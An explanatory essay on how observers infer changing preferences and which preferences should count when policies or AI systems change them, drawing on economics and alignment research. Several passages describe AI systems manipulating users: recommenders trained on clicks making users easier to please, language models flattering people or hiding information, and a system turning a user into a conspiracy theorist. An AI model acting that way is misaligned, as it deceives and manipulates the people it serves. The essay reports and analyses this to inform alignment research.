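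Evans and colleagues then gave the program three trips by one person, who went to the doughnut shop twice and took the long route to the café once. A model without hyperbolic discounting infers that this person prefers doughnuts and treats the detour as random. Their program put the probability that the person prefers the café at 0.59. Of 50 people who saw the same trips, 54% thought the person preferred the café, with a margin of error of 7 points, so this is weak evidence that most people would. Agreement with people's judgments also doesn't show that the inference is correct, and Evans and colleagues wanted future work to find other standards. Their model keeps the person's preferences fixed across the three trips, so the program could not detect a change in them.

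Observers can also use evidence besides choices, such as a smoker's statement that she wants to quit. But speaking is behaviour too, so her statement helps only if the observer assumes that she is probably sincere. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) shows theoretically that recording how long people take to choose can make their rewards identifiable when their choices alone do not. Using response times requires a model of how they depend on preferences, which is another assumption about the planner.

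### Three days of tea, three days of coffee

Suppose a woman orders tea for three days and then coffee for the next three. Each day she has a 90% chance of ordering the drink she prefers, and at the start she was equally likely to prefer either. Her preference either changed once, after the third day, or didn't change at all.

If her preference changed from tea to coffee, she ordered her preferred drink all six times, and the probability of this record is ½ × 0.9⁶, or about 0.266. If her preference never changed, she made three mistakes, either in the first three days or in the last three, and the probability is 0.9³ × 0.1³, or 0.000729, whichever drink she prefers. The record is about 364.5 times as probable with the change as without it.

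The observer also has to consider how likely such a change was in the first place. If h is the chance that her preference changes from one day to the next, the odds in favour of the change are

364.5 × h / (1 − h).

| Daily chance of change | Average time between changes | Odds after six days | Chance of coffee on day seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 days | 19 to 1 for a change | 84% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 days | 2.7 to 1 for no change | 61% |

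The forecasts differ because she will probably order coffee again on day seven if her preference changed. Without a change, the observer cannot tell which three orders were mistakes, so tea and coffee are equally likely. Allowing for changes on other days barely affects the forecasts. The two explanations are equally likely when h is about 0.0027, or roughly one change a year.

Two observers who see the same orders can therefore reach opposite conclusions because they assume different rates of change. Six orders are too few to estimate the rate, so the observer needs a longer record of her choices or the choices of people like her. More orders would also make the assumed rate matter less. After five days of tea and five of coffee, the odds of a change are about 30 to 1 even if h is 0.001.

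The assumed error rate also matters. If she orders the wrong drink 30% of the time, the record is only about 6.4 times as probable with a change as without one. Even if the daily chance of a change is 0.05, the odds are then about 3 to 1 against one. An observer who underestimates how often people make mistakes will infer too many changes of taste.

The calculation also assumes that her mistakes are independent. If the café ran out of tea for three days, one cause explains all three coffee orders. She may also have a stable preference for variety and switch every three days, in which case she will order tea on day seven.

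Alternatively, she may always have liked coffee better but had to find that out. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies this case, in which behaviour changes while the reward function stays fixed. In one of its examples, a user of a film service tries many genres before discovering that she likes thrillers most.

They first assume only that the user's average loss from poor choices shrinks towards zero. The service can then recommend well by copying her latest choice, with a total loss barely larger than the limit on hers. But no method is guaranteed to learn how much she values each genre. Once she has settled on thrillers, she may watch too little else for the service to tell whether she likes comedies almost as much or far less.

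If her choices instead follow the noisily rational formula and her estimates of her own tastes become accurate quickly enough, the service can learn those values from how often she chooses each genre. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove these results for tastes that never change. If an observer allows that people may also change their tastes, three days of tea and then three of coffee could mean that someone discovered she preferred coffee or that her preference changed.

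### Rewards that switch or drift

Some methods allow the reward function to change but limit how it does so. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, look for the explanation with the fewest changes. Their algorithm starts at the end of the period and works backwards for as long as a single reward function can explain the policy. When none can, it marks a change and starts again from there. They prove that this minimises the number of changes. Adams and colleagues used a similar approach for tobacco, but minimised the size of the changes in taste rather than their number.

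Suppose the woman orders tea with 90% probability on each of the first three days and coffee with 90% probability on each of the last three. If the drinks have no later effects, the algorithm finds one change. But it needs those probabilities, which cannot be determined from six orders, so Shehab and colleagues also developed a version for probabilities estimated from limited data.

The algorithm finds no change if a constant reward function can explain the behaviour. It would attribute the extra coffee on Fridays to the chance to sleep late, even if the woman really liked coffee better on Fridays. The number of changes it finds is therefore the fewest that could explain the behaviour. Shehab and colleagues also offer a method for rewards that combine a few features whose weights vary over time. They tested their methods in gridworlds, simulated worlds made of squares, where they could compare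 the inferred rewards with the true ones.

Researchers who study animals have developed other methods because an animal's goals may change as it gets tired or full. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) describes an approach by Ashwood and colleagues in which the reward is a mixture of a few "goal maps" whose weights change smoothly. For a mouse in a maze, one map might give a high reward for reaching water and another for reaching its nest. As the mouse drinks, the weight on the water map falls. The paper's own method lets the reward switch abruptly between a few functions. For the woman's orders, a smooth model would spread her change of taste over several days, while a switching model could place it between the third and fourth days.

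An observer could also keep the mouse's reward function fixed by treating thirst as part of the mouse's state. Becker did the same for people when he put past consumption into the utility function. Whether the mouse's goals changed therefore depends partly on how the observer describes its state.

*Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) tested a method for recovering time-varying rewards, first in two simulations (a gridworld and the spacecraft-landing task Lunar Lander) and then on mice in a maze and mice moving freely. The researchers knew the true rewards only in the simulations, so for the mice the best available check is how well a method predicts their behaviour. This check is limited because very different reward functions can predict the same behaviour perfectly, as Cao and colleagues proved.

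An observer who needs an estimate while the agent is still acting can give older choices less weight. Suppose the observer starts with a 50% estimate that the woman will order coffee, then moves it halfway to 100% each time she orders coffee and halfway to 0% each time she orders tea. After three teas the estimate is about 6%, and if she then orders three coffees, it rises to about 88%. An average of all six orders would be 50%. But when her taste is stable, a single mistaken order of tea would cut an estimate of 90% to 45%. Smaller steps would make the estimate less sensitive to mistakes but slower to follow real changes.

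*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) uses steps of constant size for this reason. Its algorithm does not require information about when or how often the reward jumps, but the analysis of how well it tracks these jumps assumes that they follow a Markov chain, a process in which the chance of each change depends only on the present state.

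### Preference data that go out of date

Developers often train AI systems on people's ratings or comparisons of the systems' behaviour, and these judgements may become outdated during training. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) suggests that people who watch an agent learn reward it for trying at first and later expect it to succeed. To check this, the researchers compared the scores people had given to similar stretches of behaviour. In tasks that required longer planning and exploration, the scores were not consistently similar.

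Changing standards could explain this, but so could careless scoring. Even if standards did change, the raters may have wanted the same thing throughout, an agent that ends up doing the task well. In that case, they preferred effort early on because they believed that praising it would help produce such an agent.

*Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) addresses outdated rankings in direct preference optimisation (DPO), a way of training language models on pairs of answers that people have ranked. Standard DPO treats old and new rankings alike, while the paper's method, NS-DPO, gives older rankings less weight. NS-DPO did better than standard DPO in a simulation with controlled preference changes. The paper also tests it on the language model Llama 2 with several kinds and strengths of change, and considers another method that keeps only recent rankings. Both methods work best when the developer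 has some idea of how quickly preferences change, because discarding old rankings wastes good evidence if preferences have not changed.

A model can also infer someone's preferences from examples in its context, without further training. *In-Context Reward Adaptation* proposes this as a way to keep up with people whose preferences change. But the context may contain outdated examples. The survey *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) warns that behaviour that was ideal before the reward changed can mislead a model afterwards, especially one trained to imitate successful histories.

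An assistant can keep up with changing preferences better if it asks for feedback after acting on someone's behalf. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that without such feedback, an assistant's mistakes can grow in proportion to the number of choices it makes, even if the person's preferences change only once. Suppose an assistant orders the woman's drinks for 100 days, and she switches from tea to coffee on one of them, with each day equally likely. Without feedback, the best it can do is order tea for the first 50 days and coffee for the last 50, which gives her the wrong drink on about 25 days on average. If she tells it after the first wrong drink that she wanted coffee, it makes only one mistake.

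This assumes that her complaint always shows what she now prefers, and that the assistant's orders do not change her tastes. If she sometimes asks for coffee on a whim, an assistant that follows every complaint will keep switching to drinks she does not generally prefer. An assistant that waits for three complaints in a row will make fewer of these mistakes, but it will bring her at least three wrong drinks after every real change.

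## Which preferences should count when a policy or an AI system changes them?

Economists usually judge a policy by how well it satisfies people's preferences. Suppose a town closes its centre to cars. Most residents opposed the plan, but two years later most would vote to keep it. Some have only learnt that their fears about traffic were wrong. Others have come to enjoy walking and no longer care about parking outside the shops. The closure made this second group worse off by their old preferences but better off by their new ones.

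Hargreaves Heap (2024), in *What to Do about Preference Change?*, calls preference change a "blind spot" of economics because it makes behaviour harder to explain and policies harder to recommend, yet economists have largely ignored it. He looks to philosophy and politics for ways to deal with it.

People can change their minds about which preferences they would rather have, so asking them, as Ullmann-Margalit suggested, may not help. Voorhoeve (2006) argues in *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare* that this weakens the case for equating a person's welfare with satisfying her preferences at all.

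### Improvement in small steps

In *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, the economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker (2013) compares judging a policy by preferences that the policy changes to measuring a table with a rod whose length depends on the table. He thinks this problem is why economists such as Stigler and Becker held on to fixed preferences. He proposes assuming instead that preferences are adaptive, meaning that anyone who prefers y to x while used to x still prefers y once used to y. For example, a Berliner who would rather live in Paris would still prefer Paris after getting used to living there.

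Someone with adaptive preferences may still want to keep doing whatever she does now. Suppose a woman drives to work five days a week. Each day of cycling would be worth 2 points to her, but until she gets used to a new routine, the change subtracts the square of the number of days changed. Cycling all five days would score 10 − 25 = −15, compared with 0 for driving, so she would refuse to switch. If she already cycled every day, she would also refuse to go back to driving every day, because that would score −25, compared with 10 for cycling.

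But she would agree to cycle one day a week, since 2 − 1 is more than 0. Once she is used to that, she would agree to a second day, and so on up to five. She would not agree to any step in the other direction. Von Weizsäcker calls such a series an improvement sequence and uses it to rank five days of cycling above none.

The ranking makes sense only if no sequence of improvements leads back to its starting point. The woman who paid to swap paintings and then paid to swap back would end up where she started, but her preferences are not adaptive. Von Weizsäcker gives a harder case, in which the preferences are adaptive. A person used to A ranks the options B, A, C, from best to worst. Once used to B she ranks them C, B, A, and once used to C she ranks them A, C, B. She goes from A to B to C and back to A, and counts every move as an improvement.

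Von Weizsäcker proves that if preferences are adaptive, a sequence of improvements cannot go in a circle, under some further conditions, for instance that preferences vary smoothly and that people always prefer more of everything. *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability* (von Weizsäcker 2014), a published summary, states that improvement sequences avoid circles if and only if preferences are adaptive.

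He cites studies in which people who have consumed more of a good later demand more of it as evidence that real preferences are adaptive. These studies are relevant, but people also grow tired of things. He also cites the success of Western society as "proof", which is much weaker evidence, since a society could succeed for many other reasons.

A more basic doubt is whether people want a series of improvements, as von Weizsäcker assumes, when they know their preferences will change along the way. A man might accept each small increase in his drinking when it comes, yet be horrified now by where the increases would lead. Von Weizsäcker also praises entrepreneurs who launch products that most people would have voted against but later come to value. If the product itself produced that approval, the approval is doubtful evidence that people are better off.

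### A news app that changes its reader

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) raises the same problem for AI systems. In its example, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. The assistant is in much the same position as the Russian nobleman's wife, except that it may have helped to produce the later request. If its developers trained it to maximise Alice's future satisfaction, it may have learnt that soothing her worries about health works better than encouraging good habits.

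Reinforcement learning usually starts from a Markov decision process, a model with a single reward function. Carroll and colleagues extend it to a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, which has five parts:

- S, the possible states of the world
- A, the actions that the system can take
- Θ, the person's possible "cognitive states", each written θ, which include her preferences, beliefs and emotions
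- R_θ(s, a, s′), the score that a person in cognitive state θ gives to action a when it leads from state s to state s′
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that action a leads to a new state of the world s′ and a new cognitive state θ′

The system influences the person if her cognitive states develop differently from how they would have developed if it had done nothing.

Suppose a man asks a news app for local news and uses it on three evenings. If the app shows him local news, he scores each evening 5. If it shows him celebrity gossip instead, he scores the first evening 2, but he acquires a taste for gossip and scores the other two 10 each. By his original preferences, the gossip evenings are worth 2, 1 and 1. Gossip is better by 22 to 15 if we add up the scores he gives at the time, but local news is better by 15 to 4 if we use his original preferences.

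The total of 22 assumes that a point is worth the same before and after his taste changes. If his later points are worth only half as much, gossip scores 2 + 5 + 5 = 12 and loses. Pettigrew's critics raised this difficulty about a person's past and future selves. A company that adds up clicks faces it too, because it counts every click equally, whatever the app has done to the person clicking.

A follower of Becker might include the man's tastes in the state of the world and keep one reward function. Carroll and colleagues prove that designers can always do this once they have decided how to score each possible history. But they still have to decide whether three evenings of gossip should score 22 or 4.

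### Eight ways to score the change

Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of what an aligned system should maximise. To apply them to the news app, suppose it must show the same kind of story on all three evenings, and that showing local news leaves his preferences as they would have been without it. Suppose also that, under his changed preferences, each evening of gossip would score 10 and each evening of local news 3.

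| Notion | Preferences that score each evening | Gossip | Local news | What the app shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those he has that evening | 22 | 15 | Gossip |
| Myopic reward | Those he has that evening, ignoring later ones | 2 | 5 | Local news |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those he has that evening, if the app has not altered them | Not allowed | 15 | Local news |
| Initial reward | Those he started with | 4 | 15 | Local news |
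| Final reward | Those he ends up with | 30 | 15 | Gossip |
| Natural shifts reward | Those he would have had without the app | 4 | 15 | Local news |
| Privileged reward | Those the designers consider correct | 4 or 30 | 15 or 9 | Depends on the designers |
| ParetoUD | Every set he could come to have | 4 and 30 | 15 and 9 | Local news |

Three of the notions score each moment by the preferences a person has then. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning on clicks come closest to maximising real-time reward, which gives them an incentive to make users easier to please. Myopic reward removes the incentive to plan such a change, but a system that maximises it can still cause one. If the first evening of gossip scored 6, the app would show it and change the man's taste without taking that change into account. He would prefer each step at the time,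 so von Weizsäcker might call the result an improvement. Constrained real-time reward forbids the app to change how his preferences develop, but the same rule would stop a tutor from giving a pupil a love of reading.

Optimizing initial reward can lock people into the preferences they start with, even though the system ignores whatever they later come to want and so seems to have no reason to influence them. If a therapy chatbot learns what a user likes while he still endorses unhealthy ways of thinking, it may keep encouraging those ways of thinking and make it harder for him to question them.

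Maximising a person's initial reward can also push them away from their initial preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from Parfit in which Derek wants above all to be a poet but would dislike the life once he had it. A system that maximises his initial reward urges him to become a poet and then keeps him at it, although he now scores every step at −10.

Final reward doesn't count what people wanted before the system influenced them, so it permits any influence they end up approving of. Carroll and colleagues think it resembles the usual way of training language models on human feedback, in which people compare finished answers. A model can do well in these comparisons by flattering people or hiding information from them.

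Natural shifts reward allows for growth that would have happened anyway, but it gives a tutor no credit for helping a pupil develop better preferences than she would have developed alone. It also fails in the case of Derek, who would have kept his ambition without the system. Privileged reward lets designers choose which preferences count, such as those a person would have if she were calm and fully informed. The designers then have to work out what those preferences are, and a system that pursues them may still lead the person away from them, as Derek's case shows.

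Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, allows a system to act only in ways that are at least as good as doing nothing under every set of preferences the person could come to have. Among these, the system must choose an option that can't be improved under one set of preferences without being made worse under another. Outcomes are compared separately under each set of preferences, so nobody has to decide how many of the man's old points one new point is worth. The drawback is that doing nothing is often the only choice that qualifies.

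### The same scores at the gym

Suppose the three evenings of gossip were three evenings of exercise instead, and the man's preferences changed in the same way. He scores the first session 2, then comes to love exercise and scores the other two 10 each. By his original preferences, the three sessions are worth 2, 1 and 1. Many people would want a fitness app to influence him like this. But the scores are the same as in the gossip case, so any rule that depends only on the scores must treat the two cases alike. If it stops the news app from cultivating a taste for gossip, it also stops the fitness app from cultivating a taste for exercise.

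Carroll and colleagues compare two cases. In one, a system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, who will then want it to show him more conspiracies. In the other, an AI trainer can nudge Diana into exercising when she is tired, and she is later glad of the nudges. They give both cases the same mathematical structure and conclude that this structure may not contain enough information to identify the right behaviour.

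Knowing how a preference changed can help decide whether it should count. If Bob's new preference for more conspiracy stories derives from false beliefs the system gave him, designers could score the stories by what he would want if he knew the truth. Carroll and colleagues mention this option but doubt that engineers can fully separate beliefs from preferences in practice. This approach also doesn't settle the newsreader's case, since he may have acquired his taste for gossip without believing anything false.

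### How far ahead the system plans

If the news app maximises real-time reward and plans only one evening ahead, it shows local news, which scores 5, rather than gossip, which scores 2. If it plans two evenings ahead, it shows gossip, which totals 12 compared with 10 for local news. In Bob's case, influence gives a higher total only if the system plans at least three steps ahead. He scores each step at 10 if the system leaves him alone. The first conspiracy story scores −100 and each later one 100, so influence totals 0 over two steps, compared with 20 without it, and 100 over three steps, compared with 30.

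Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a simplified setting in which a person has two possible sets of preferences and cannot return to the first set after switching to the second. If the long-run average score is higher after the change than it could be without it, a system that maximises real-time reward and plans far enough ahead will always cause the change. For example, if changing someone's tastes lowered the score by 1,000 points at first and then added 5 points every evening, the gains would offset the loss after 200 evenings.

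A system that plans ahead can also discover kinds of influence that take many steps, which is a reason to keep its planning horizon short. But a short horizon has risks too. Clickbait gets clicks immediately but later reduces users' trust in the recommendations. A system that looks only one step ahead will show it, while one that plans further ahead may not. Carroll and colleagues report that this was among YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. The best horizon therefore depends on whether a particular kind of influence benefits the system late or does its damage late.

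### Do AI systems change what people want?

Experiments on emotional support show that using an AI system can change what people choose afterwards. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people to recall a recent emotional experience and say whether they would rather discuss it with a person or a chatbot. They then randomly assigned each participant to one or the other for a five-minute text conversation. The chatbot was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other. The final sample included 529 people who talked to a chatbot and 415 who talked to a person.

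Only those who had chosen the chatbot rated its support above a human's. But talking to it made people more willing to choose it in the future, whether or not they had wanted it the first time. Because people were randomly assigned to talk to the chatbot, this is good evidence that the conversations caused the shift.

Shi and colleagues also ran a 28-day study with OpenAI, in which 981 people had short daily conversations with an AI. Their preferences moved towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations turned personal. Simply getting used to a chatbot is therefore unlikely to explain the change.

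These may be changes of opinion rather than of fundamental preferences. Before the conversations, participants expected humans to be more supportive than AI, by 0.79 points on the rating scale (0.43 standard deviations), but also more judgemental, by 1.32 points (0.71 standard deviations). These two expectations were the best predictors of whom people chose. Someone who finds a chatbot kinder than she expected may choose it again because she still wants support without judgement. A shift among people whose opinion of the chatbot had stayed the same would be better evidence that their tastes had changed.

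*Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with artificial characters. Of 1,182 people who answered a first survey, 439 answered another about a year later, and the study corrected statistically for the dropouts. Those who kept using the chatbots for companionship tended to have less contact with people, which predicted lower well-being. The study did not assign anyone to use a chatbot, so loneliness may have come first. It also did not measure preferences. If sustained use does lower well-being while making people want more of it, a company that measures only how well it satisfies users' current preferences will miss the harm.

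The case against recommender systems often relies on examples and models. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, write that a weekend of YouTube recommendations can turn a casual listener into an obsessed fan, but they cite no experiment for this. Even if it happens, Becker would say the listener had built up skill at appreciating the music. In earlier work on estimating how recommendations shift preferences, Carroll and others used simulated users.

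More general psychological evidence makes such shifts plausible. Kanwal and Tran review studies in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their preferences were weak or uncertain. A recommender that persuades someone to pick an unfamiliar song might therefore raise her opinion of it a little, even if she doesn't enjoy the song.

### Norms, reasons and consent

Some researchers would give preferences a smaller role. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that developers align an AI system with standards suited to its social role, which the people affected should negotiate. Such standards could distinguish between the two apps. People hire trainers partly to be pushed, so a fitness app might be allowed to encourage a taste for exercise, while a news app should not encourage a taste for gossip in someone who asked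 for local news.

This uses information that the scores leave out, which is an advantage over all eight notions. But the people who negotiate the standards have their own preferences, and AI systems may have shaped those too. The standards would also have to cover hard cases within a role, such as how long a trainer may keep nudging Diana after she tells it to stop.

Another rule would allow influence only when it works by giving people reasons they can assess. That would rule out deceiving Bob and allow a doctor's chatbot to explain why smoking is dangerous. But the rule seems too strict for tastes that people acquire by practice. Diana comes to like exercise by exercising, and she doesn't need an argument for that to happen.

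Kanwal and Tran want developers to govern how preferences change, so that the changes are coherent, well informed, free of manipulation and endorsed on reflection. The newsreader may endorse his taste for gossip once he has it, so endorsement afterwards is too easy to obtain. If designers require endorsement both before and after the change, they will often have to do nothing, as with ParetoUD.

Their distinction between short-term wants and longer commitments is more helpful. If the man wants to be someone who knows what is happening in his town, both before and after his taste changes, that commitment counts against gossip at both times, though it settles the matter only while he keeps it.

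Carroll and colleagues suggest that future models could let people express preferences about changes in their own preferences. Diana could then authorise the trainer's nudges in advance, and the newsreader could tell the app not to try to change his tastes. Alice gave her assistant such an instruction when she told it to refuse her later requests for unhealthy food, but the assistant still has to decide what to do when she withdraws that instruction.
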